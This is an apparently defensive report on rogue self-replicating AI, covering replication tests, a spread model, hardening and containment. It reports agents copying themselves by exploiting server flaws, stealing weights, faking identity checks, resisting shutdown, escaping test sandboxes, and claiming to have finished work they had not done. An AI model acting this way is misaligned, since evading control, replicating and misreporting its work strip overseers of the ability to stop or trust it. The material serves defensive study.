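# Hardening and containment as alternatives to hunting rogue AI

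## What rogue AI is, and three ways to defend against it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. Defenders worry most about a rogue AI that copies itself onto other people's computers, because turning off one machine would not stop it. They can prepare in three ways. Hardening makes computers, networks and infrastructure difficult to break into and damage. Containment limits where a system can go and how much computing power, money and network access it can obtain. Pursuit, or hunting, means searching for copies and disabling them, including on machines the defender does not own. The choice among these matters partly because of cost and partly because constant pursuit may make the copies better at hiding.

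Researchers and regulators mostly use a broader term, loss of control, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take it to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They separate a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that oversight stops being practical, from an active form, in which the system's behaviour gets around oversight. Rogue AI belongs to the active form. An AI can go rogue without malice or a wish for freedom. For example, an agent told to keep a service running may copy itself because more copies help keep it running.

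Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale that grades cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt what follows). If an agent gets loose and its operator switches it off an hour later, the case has low persistence, however much damage the agent did in that hour. Replication raises persistence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model), the application code, and the software environment in which both run. A rogue population is the set of running copies that descend from one or more rogue systems, including copies that have changed along the way. The population sustains itself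 if it makes new copies at least as fast as it loses old ones, without human help.

The definition includes the weights, which matters in practice because many AI agents are small programs that send each question to a model on its developer's servers. Such a program can spread widely, but every copy stops working if the developer closes the account. Closing the account would not stop a replica that carries its own weights.

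Not every self-copying AI is rogue. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release an AI worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) from an agent that replicates on its own initiative. The first case begins as ordinary crime or espionage, and becomes the second if the worm starts doing things its owner never wanted. Hardening computers against break-ins works the same way in both cases.

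### What a system needs in order to replicate

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published "The Rogue Replication Threat Model" in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues, it defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The most detailed public breakdown of the steps comes from *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced AI. The institute worked backwards from the outcome to identify four abilities an agent would need.

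The agent must first obtain its weights. If the developer keeps the model private, this means getting a very large file out of a guarded environment, and the tests vary in how strong the protections are, up to encrypting the weights. The agent must also obtain resources, meaning money or computing power. In one task, it must open an account with a cloud provider, passing simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must fake a selfie and a matching identity card well enough to pass a simple version of the "know your customer" identity check that banks and payment firms use. Then it must replicate onto the new machines by installing the weights, starting them up and running an agent program on top. In the hardest version, the copy must be able to replicate in turn. Finally, the agent must persist, keeping its access to the machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

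The results are for models from early 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report in *RepliBench*, the full paper behind the tests, that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9. Models rented servers, wrote self-propagating programs and got weights out past simple security, but they failed the identity checks and could not set up copies that kept running robustly. The paper concludes that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at that time, but were improving quickly.

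The institute reasons that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, which gives some reassurance while models still fail some of them. But a model that passes every task may still be unable to string them together. The testers also saw models claim to have finished work they had not begun, or notice that the environment was a simulation and then refuse, so a low score may understate ability.

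Two of the four steps are also avoidable. If the model's weights are already public (an "open-weight" model), nobody needs to steal them, and an agent that breaks into a machine does not have to pay for it. Agents that do pay might earn the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) analyzes existing techniques and describes systems that could fund and extend their own operation without human involvement. It presents such systems as a near-term possibility but does not report an agent that has done this.

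### What later tests have shown

The evidence on replication comes from laboratories, where the researchers choose the targets. Air and colleagues at the security laboratory Palisade Research ran the fullest test of the break-in route in May 2026. In a single instruction, they told an agent to enter a named server, extract its login credentials, and use them to install a full working copy of a model on it. The server ran a web application with one planted flaw of a common type. The agent had to find the flaw, work out how to exploit it, transfer the model's weights to the server (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model), and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered questions.

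Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 19% of attempts, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. However, the Claude and GPT models were installing Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. The 81% therefore measures skill at hacking and installation, but not at stealing a private model's weights. A rogue Claude would have to steal its own weights first or do without them.

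The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw on each, with no further human input. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". That seems a fair description of the threat, though it also makes it sound less dramatic. Ordinary worms have no planner and carry a fixed set of attacks.

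Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the agent's task easy. The servers had no web application firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests, and they stored login credentials where real applications rarely would. Every target had graphics processors (GPUs) big enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. The agent also did not have to find its target. The researchers think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test it.

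Anthropic, the developer of Claude, addressed that bottleneck in experiments it published on 12 October 2026, which considered badly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes, instead of scarce GPU servers. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights, a rough measure of size) could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. With some security steps removed, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it. Anthropic extrapolated that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and expected such replicators to spread slowly. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, as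 Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports. His complaint about urgency has merit, because a trend extrapolated from simplified tests is weak evidence for a date. But the older objection that models are too big to move and need too much computing power to run now looks weaker.

A system that can replicate may never try, so ability alone does not settle the risk. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) makes this point and cites an earlier finding that 11 of 32 AI systems could already replicate when they had access to the target. The study gave agents control of a cluster of servers and put them under operational pressure, and Air and colleagues note that over half of the models attempted to replicate. Liu and colleagues applied harsher pressure, telling each agent to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting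 its instances down. To escape, an agent had to set up a new, separate deployment that the process would not touch. Most of the 21 model variants responded by launching more instances, but 14 never completed the move, and several kept adding copies to the deployment that was under attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a 70% success rate. Because staying available was the whole task, these trials show what agents do to achieve an assigned goal. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would replicate unprompted, and Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations up to 2025.

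Reviews of the field have been cautious. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on how well they measure what they claim to measure and whether the results would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they had on it conflicted. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025, before the Palisade and Anthropic experiments. They add that some of the doubt may be permanent, because no responsible researcher can test a replicator by releasing it on the open internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, said that loss of control would require a combination of abilities, used in sequence over long periods in real environments, that was "beyond current systems". The Palisade chain has since combined these abilities in sequence, though for under three hours and against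 weak targets.

By mid-October 2026 nobody had publicly documented a self-sustaining rogue population in the wild, although AI agents had broken out of test environments that year. The lack of reports is somewhat reassuring, because a large population of big models would move enormous files and load GPUs heavily, and somebody would probably notice. It is weaker evidence against a small population on neglected household devices, which could go unseen for much longer.

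### What each defence acts on

Hardening, containment and pursuit are working terms, not standard ones, and they differ in what they act on. Hardening strengthens the targets in advance, containment restricts the AI's movement and supply, and pursuit goes after its copies.

Suppose a rogue copy is running on a rented server and tries to enter a university's computers. If the university has already repaired the flaw the copy tries to use, that is hardening. If the cloud company blocks suspicious outgoing connections, or refuses to rent a second server to a customer with a forged identity, that is containment. If a government agency traces the copy to the server of a small foreign firm that doesn't know it is there, and enters the server to delete it, that is pursuit. Owners harden their own machines, and the companies that supply computing power, payments and network access can contain rogue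 copies. Pursuit requires someone with the skill to find copies and the legal authority to access other people's machines.

The part of hardening usually called resilience limits the harm a copy of a rogue AI can do once it has got in. It includes backups, spare equipment and rehearsed recovery. These measures don't keep intruders out, so they may make each copy less damaging without reducing the number of copies.

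Detection and eviction are not specific to any one of the three defenses. Detection means finding out that a copy is present, and hunters need it more than anyone. Eviction means removing an intruder from machines that the defender owns. The university has to do this whenever hardening fails, whatever its view of hunting, and the cloud company does it when it closes the account of a customer that turns out to be a rogue agent. Wiping a server is eviction if the defender owns it and pursuit if somebody else does, even if the commands are identical.

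Air and colleagues list very large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-serving processes and network scanning as signs that defenders could detect. They say detection is still difficult because their agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, and because people who work with AI routinely move large models between GPU servers. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant.

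### A simple model of spread

Whether a population grows depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease the reproduction number, R. A rough version for rogue AI needs three quantities. Say that a copy tries c hosts a day, where a host is any machine it might run on and a try may be a break-in or an attempt to rent. A fraction v of those tries succeed. The copy survives for L days on average. Then it makes c × v new copies a day for L days, so

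R = c × v × L.

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Hardening lowers v, containment lowers c, and pursuit lowers L. Eviction also lowers L on machines whose owners are watching, so a defender who never hunts can still shorten the lives of copies there.

R measures the size of each generation relative to the last, but not how quickly generations follow one another. If every copy has the same chance, 1/L, of being removed each day, then each day the population gains cv new copies per existing copy and loses a fraction 1/L of its existing copies. It therefore grows at a rate of cv − 1/L per day.

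Suppose a copy tries two hosts a day (c = 2), one try in ten succeeds (v = 0.1), and the copy lasts ten days (L = 10). Then R = 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2, and the growth rate is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a day. The population doubles about once a week, so one copy becomes about 20 in a month and about 8,000 in three months. Halving any one factor brings R to 1, which holds the population steady, so a defender who changes only one factor has to cut it by more than half to make the population shrink.

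| Change from the starting case | c | v | L | R | Growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | +0.10 | doubles in about 7 days |
| Hardening halves v | 2 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 0 | holds steady |
| Hardening cuts v by 60% | 2 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.8 | −0.02 | halves in about 35 days |
| Containment cuts c by 60% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 | −0.02 | halves in about 35 days |
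| Pursuit cuts L by 60% | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.05 | halves in about 14 days |
| All three fall by 25% | 1.5 | 0.075 | 7.5 | 0.84 | −0.02 | halves in about 33 days |

In the table, the same proportional cut gives the same R whichever factor it applies to, but a cut in L clears the population faster because copies die sooner as well as leaving fewer descendants. Removal therefore has an advantage over prevention once a population exists. Modest cuts to several factors also multiply, so if R is 2, cutting each factor by a little over a fifth brings R below 1.

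To get R below 1, a defender must cut it by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/R, which is half when R is 2 and nine-tenths when R is 10. Limited coverage, the share of machines that a defence reaches, makes this harder. Suppose a security measure stops 80% of break-ins on machines that have it, and 60% of machines have it. It lowers v by 48%, which reduces R from 2 to 1.04, so the population still grows.

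All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured c, v or L for a rogue population, because there is none to measure, and L = 10 only loosely matches the median detection time above, since removal comes after detection and many owners never look. With the laboratory figures of one attempt every 45 minutes and an 81% success rate, ten days of survival would make R about 260. Palisade's public simulator works from such figures and reaches 13,000 copies in twelve hours by assuming that targets never run out, as The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports. Sixteen rounds of copying at those rates would produce about that many. The researchers call it an upper limit. The gap between an R of 260 and an R of 2 shows how much depends on what the simulation leaves out, chiefly the search for suitable machines and the defences on them.

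The formula also treats every host as equally exposed, but exposure varies across real networks. An average v of 0.1 could mean that one try in ten succeeds on every machine, or that 91% succeed on a neglected tenth of machines and 1% on the rest. If copies on the neglected machines mostly try others like them, R among those machines is about 18, and better security elsewhere will barely lower it. The formula also leaves out the supply of hosts, which any growing population eventually uses up, and luck, which matters a great deal at the start. With R at 2 and a constant daily chance of removal, there is an even chance that a single first copy's line will die out.

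It also holds c, v and L fixed, but copies may learn from failed attempts and share what they learn, and the variants that a defence stops least often will leave the most descendants. A copy that stays dormant for months tries no hosts and moves no files, so it adds nothing to R while it waits and gives a detector little to find. Defenders could see the active population fall to zero and stop looking while enough dormant copies remain to restart it.

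## Hardening: making computers and infrastructure harder to enter and damage

Hardening lowers v in the model above, the share of a copy's attempts that succeed. To use someone else's machine, an intruder needs a flaw or a password to get in, then enough control to run its own programs, and often a route to something more valuable, such as a GPU, a model file or the controls of a pump. Defenders can obstruct each step. Nobody has tried these defenses against a rogue population, so the evidence comes from laboratory worms, a repair competition and the everyday work of fixing software.

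### What hardening changes

Most real attacks use publicly known flaws, unpatched systems and careless settings, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The most basic form of hardening is therefore to fix known problems. When someone finds a software flaw, they confirm it and report it to the people who maintain the program, who then write, test and release a patch, a corrected piece of software. Each affected machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused worldwide disruption in 2017 through a flaw whose patch had been available for months.

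Developers can also prevent many flaws at once by changing the programming language they use. In C, a program can accidentally read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use, and attackers exploit this to run their own commands. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors, but they don't prevent other mistakes, such as treating text that a visitor typed into a form as a command.

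An intruder with a valid password may not need a software flaw, so hardening also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen password. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a hardware key. Under the rule of least privilege, each account can do only what its owner's job requires. Zero-trust systems check every request, including those from inside the organisation's own network. If a clinic's receptionist can open the appointment calendar but can't install software, a rogue copy that steals the receptionist's password can see some private information but can't use the account to install the software it needs to run.

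AI developers must also guard the weights of their private models and the accounts that control their data centres. An account that can start jobs on thousands of GPUs would give a stolen model somewhere to run. Companies can encrypt the weights, restrict which programs may read them, and require two people to approve any export. Protecting the weights is difficult because the model itself might try to steal them, and it already runs on the machines that hold them.

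Even ordinary theft of model weights is hard to rule out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American policy research organisation, that without government help it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. The finding concerns states and other well-resourced thieves, but an AI with similar skills would face the same barriers. None of these barriers applies to open-weight models.

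Power stations and waterworks need a different kind of protection, because their computers control physical equipment. An interlock blocks a dangerous action whatever the computer commands. A spring-loaded valve that opens when a boiler reaches a certain pressure has no software to hack. Engineers can get a similar effect by choosing a chlorine pump too small to poison the water supply even at full speed. Manual fallback means a crew can run the plant by hand with the computers off. This requires handwheels, written procedures and practice.

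### Barriers and resilience

Patches, access checks and encryption are barriers that keep intruders out or stop them from getting further in. Interlocks, manual fallback and backups provide resilience, which limits the harm after a barrier fails. Suppose intruders try to break into a water company 40 times a year, one try in 20 succeeds, and each success stops the service for ten days. The company loses 20 days of service a year. Better barriers that halve the success rate would save ten days. A crew that can restore the service by hand within a day would save at least 18, even if the number of successful break-ins stayed the same.

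The case for resilience is strongest where recovery is slow. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI can now find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure operators take months to discover an incident and recover from it. He gives no data for either figure, and his company supplies the industry he is warning, but the mismatch doesn't depend on the exact numbers. He recommends that operators regularly save known-safe copies of a system's state so they have something to restore.

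Participants in RAND exercises built around a "robot insurgency" also favoured hardening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that their three priorities were more resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan. They stressed that this work had to happen before the crisis. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends strengthening infrastructure against AI-run cyberattacks. These are expert judgements, not tests of whether any particular measure works.

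In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the timing of investment on how bad an incident could get. He distinguishes cases where people could regain control at extreme cost from cases where they could not regain it at all, and argues that the possibility of the second kind is a reason to invest now. He calls this investment resilience, but much of it would count as barriers in this report because it is meant to restrict what an AI can attack. The argument for acting early applies to both resilience and barriers, since nobody can install an interlock in a plant that an intruder already controls, and a patch cannot prevent an attack that has already happened.

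Resilience works only for things that people can restore, such as a city's water supply. A developer can't undo the theft of weights, so weights need barriers. Resilience also does little to slow replication. Restoring a machine from a clean backup removes any copy of the AI on it, which shortens L, but a backup made after the break-in may put the copy back.

### Why one patch can stop an ordinary worm but not an adaptive one

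An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a particular flaw. If a worm has only one exploit, a machine with the right patch is immune, even if it has a dozen other flaws, and the worm dies out once enough owners have installed the patch. If the worm has many exploits, defenders can still work through the list and patch each flaw.

An AI agent that examines each target and devises an attack to suit it has no such list. Suppose a machine has n weaknesses, and an agent has the same independent chance p of exploiting each one. The chance that at least one works is

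v = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten weaknesses and p = 0.1, v is 65%. Fixing one weakness lowers v only to 61%, and the owner has to fix six to roughly halve it, to 34%. A single patch that would make the machine immune to an ordinary worm therefore barely changes its exposure to an adaptive one. Real weaknesses are neither equal nor independent, so patching an especially easily exploited flaw would lower v more than this, and patching an obscure one would lower it less.

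In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, tested an adaptive worm that ran on a small open-weight model. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and simulated household and office devices, and planted at least one known kind of weakness in each. They ran the worm 15 times, each time for seven days without human help. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. The weaknesses varied from machine to machine, so one patch would have protected only a fraction of the network.

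The 61.8% is not an estimate of how much of a real company such a worm would reach, because every machine in the test was vulnerable and could reach every other, and no defenders were looking for the worm or trying to stop it. The test also limited the worm, since the researchers deliberately gave it no stealth features and used a model well short of the best available. The main runs did not fully test whether the worm could get its computing power from the machines it captured, because the researchers supplied that power from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself on a GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Spreading and running on captured machines therefore each worked, but the researchers did not test them together at full scale. As in the earlier replication tests, they also told the worm to spread.

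The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues point out that it spread more slowly than worms that replay fixed exploits, giving defenders more time to respond, though faster hardware and more efficient models will shorten that time. But five days is half the median time companies take to detect an intrusion.

Another problem with patching is that news of a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. The Toronto team added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. With access to the public information, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Maintainers usually try to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but in open-source projects anyone can read the code and discussion, and the fix itself shows where the mistake was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*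 (2026) reports that, according to the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, AI agents can now turn such clues into working attacks, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. Releasing a patch therefore protects owners who install it quickly but may leave the others worse off than before.

Hardening against an adaptive worm therefore means quickly reducing the total number of weaknesses on each machine. Guan and colleagues recommend installing fewer software components, checking every access request, dividing up networks (a form of containment) and automating repair. Whether defenders can repair software fast enough depends largely on how much of the work AI can do.

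### How far AI speeds up repair

The best-controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, AI systems from seven teams searched for and fixed flaws in open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, mostly modelled on past ones, in real programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% found and 25% patched.

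The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. Twelve of the 18 were in Java programs, which shows that code in a memory-safe language can still have much to fix. The other six were in C, and the systems patched none of them.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could also be a proof that a flaw existed, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking several findings. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. That includes the cost of teams doing much of the same work, but it is still much less than the largest bounties for reporting a single flaw, which DARPA says run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

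The averages hide large differences among the systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest based on its code and records, found that for most teams more than 75% of patches were correct, but for two teams only 31.7% and 23.3% were, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches on a few challenges. Most of the gap in scores came from differences in reliability. The winning system kept working throughout, while two strong rivals stalled partway, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Teams can fix such faults with ordinary engineering. Wrong patches are more troublesome, since somebody has to check each patch before trusting it.

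The contest also did not cover the steps after a patch is ready, which have turned out to be the slow ones in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

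Repair went much more slowly in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real and 62% deserved a high or critical rating. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, because most of the reports were recent.

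By November the backlog had grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, of which Anthropic had marked 217, or about 0.6%, as fixed. The list had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The maintainers of curl, a program that much other software uses to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because the reports didn't describe vulnerabilities.

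The 0.6% figure makes the effort look worse than it was. The count can't include the partners' own repairs, since Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws. Anthropic had also warned in May that it probably missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them, and most of the findings were not yet public. But even allowing for all this, 15 recorded fixes in about two months is very few, and VulnCheck's complaint that AI scanning leaves maintainers to do the checking seems right.

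Many of those maintainers work nearly alone. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey in which 11 of 23 critical open-source projects had only one or two maintainers. DARPA's contest included libxml2, a program that reads a common type of data file. Its maintainer had worked for years for little income and stepped down in September 2025, a month after the final. An AI system can propose a patch for such a program in under an hour, but someone who understands the code still has to accept it.

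Paying people to fix flaws helps. Companies using Anthropic's scanning tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed to the companies not having to go through volunteers. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell programme also makes fixes easier to install by rewriting each one for the older versions that customers still use. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the two companies found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries through the programme. They didn't name the libraries or say how serious the flaws were, and anyone outside the programme has to wait for the public version of each fix.

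So far AI has sped up finding flaws much more than getting fixes onto machines. This favours attackers in the short run, because they can find and exploit a flaw without anyone's approval. It also widens the gap between well-kept and neglected software. Firefox users may now be considerably safer, while Simonovich expects a glut of unsupported software as manufacturers concentrate on newer versions. That gap matters most if rogue copies run mainly on neglected machines. The long-run balance depends on whether developers remove old flaws faster than new code adds more, and it is too early to tell from the numbers.

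### Could safeguards hold against a superintelligent agent?

All this evidence concerns attackers no better than current models. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two RAND researchers, argue that hardening could also work against a superintelligent agent, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Their reasoning, summarised in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, is that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, and they aim to make attacks slow, expensive and likely to be noticed rather than to stop every one.

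They illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time AIvan gains a new ability, the defenders add a safeguard. If AIvan can find keys on connected computers, the defenders move the keys to an air-gapped machine, one with no network connection. They also add metal shielding to block stray radio signals and switch to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. But that encryption relies on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a superintelligence might find a way.

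The last safeguard, the one-time pad, does not depend on any such assumption. Alice combines her message with a string of truly random digits at least as long as the message, and Bob uses the same string to decode it. Without the string, every message of that length is equally consistent with the coded text, so seeing the coded text c does not change the probability of any message m: P(m | c) = P(m). More intelligence doesn't help an attacker, because the coded text does not contain the information needed to recover the message. The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob exchange the digits safely, keep them secret and never reuse them.

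Limiting bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass through a connection, can protect large files by slowing their theft. At one megabit per second, the 119-gigabyte model in the Palisade experiment would take about 11 days to transfer out of a building, which gives the owner time to notice. Bandwidth limits do not protect machines from harmful commands, however, because a command to open a valve is only a few bytes long.

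To make it harder for an AI to persuade someone to let it in, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to consent. If the AI had a one in ten chance of persuading each person, and their decisions were independent, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of persuading all four in a group of four. Anyone who refused could also raise the alarm. The calculation depends heavily on independence, which would fail if all four trusted the same forged message from their director.

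One objection is that people have already beaten most of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were air-gapped. Encryption and shielding fail if someone with access hands over the key. In informal "AI box" role-plays, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and often, but not always, persuaded the human gatekeeper to release it.

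These cases are evidence against any claim that safeguards are reliable as people use them now, but weaker evidence against the claim that safeguards make attacks harder. Stuxnet was an elaborate operation against a particular site, and a rogue population that had to put that much work into each machine would hardly spread. The role-plays relied on a single gatekeeper, an arrangement that joint consent is meant to replace. Still, making attacks harder offers little reassurance where one success would be a catastrophe, and a superintelligence might find these attacks easy. RAND's hypothesis needs to be tested against capable attackers, and the Alice and Bob story is a thought experiment.

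Time is a second difficulty. The researchers accept that defenders must evaluate safeguards repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years. If AI abilities took a decade to rise from today's level to superintelligence, defenders could test each layer against the models available at the time and improve it, but if the rise took a few months, they would have to rely on whatever was already in place. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the open-source backlog suggests that people can be slow to act even when they know exactly what to fix.

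The hardest objection to answer is that so much would need protecting. Alice and Bob have only one message to guard, while a country has power stations, water supplies, food distribution, hospitals, chemical plants, weapons and a growing number of self-driving cars. An attacker could shut these down, and could also turn some of them into weapons. Even the one in 10,000 chance above rises to roughly one in ten if an AI tries at 1,000 separate sites. Securing existing systems also would not stop an AI that invented a weapon nobody had thought to defend against.

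RAND's strictest safeguards therefore suit a short list of things for which a single failure would do great harm and whose owners can tolerate slow, awkward procedures. Good candidates include model weights, the controls of nuclear weapons, and the keys that manufacturers use to approve software updates, since one stolen key could give an attacker access to millions of machines. The safeguards are impractical for ordinary servers and household devices, where a rogue population would most easily grow, because people won't accept rules such as needing four people's consent to connect a television box to the internet.

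## Containment: limiting movement, computing power and money

Containment lowers c, the number of machines a copy tries each day in the model above. Hardening depends on the owner of every target, but containment can work through the smaller number of people whose networks, clouds or chips a copy has to use. Nobody has yet had to contain a rogue population, so the evidence comes from simulations of an old computer worm and from AI agents that got out of test environments in 2026. Some layers have only been proposed. The most serious breakout came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

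### Isolation and control of outgoing connections

The innermost layer contains the AI before anything has gone wrong. Developers run risky tests in a sandbox, a group of machines cut off from the company's other systems and from the internet. An agent that can't leave the sandbox has no hosts to try, so c is zero. This layer is the easiest to organise because only the developer and its testing partners have to cooperate.

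Sandboxes fail for ordinary reasons. Realistic tests need real software, which the agents must fetch from somewhere, and every service they can reach is a possible way out. The people running the test may also set up the sandbox incorrectly. The tests that most need a sandbox are also the hardest to contain. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI turned off some safeguards for its July hacking tests.

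Developers can add a second barrier by controlling outgoing connections. The strict method is an allowlist, which lets the agent's machines reach only a short list of approved addresses. This stops a copy of the agent from sending its weights to a rented server or taking instructions from another copy, unless it can do so through an approved address. For example, if the list includes a public website where anyone can post a file, two copies can exchange messages there. Allowlists are also hard to apply outside a laboratory. A bank can limit its payment servers to a dozen addresses, but a university can't predict every site its researchers will need.

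Several barriers protect much better than one only if they fail independently, as with the joint consent that Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose. If a sandbox, an allowlist and a monitoring system all rely on one server, an agent that takes over that server may get past all three. OpenAI similarly concluded from what happened in July that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another.

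### Dividing networks and identifying agents

An organisation can limit how far a copy spreads inside its network by segmentation, which means splitting the network into parts and blocking most traffic between them. In an undivided network of 1,000 machines, a copy on one machine can try the other 999. If the organisation divides the network into 20 groups of 50, the copy can try the other 49 in its group, plus any machines it can reach through the connections allowed between groups. The network on which Guan and colleagues tested the adaptive worm was not segmented.

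Each organisation has to divide its own network, and many haven't. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists poor segmentation among the weaknesses that attackers exploit with AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). Even a divided network usually has shared systems, such as a login server or a backup service, that connect to every part. Passwords and access keys also work across the boundaries. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes how the July intruders collected credentials and used them to move into several of the company's internal clusters.

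Segmentation gives defenders more time to respond, which helps only if somebody is monitoring the network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently had its own staff attack two infrastructure operators that had asked for a test. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at the first operator, they took over several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing. The second operator caught and isolated the initial attempt. The attackers were people and the sample is tiny, but operators that ask for a test are probably more careful than most, and one of these two still failed to detect the intrusion.

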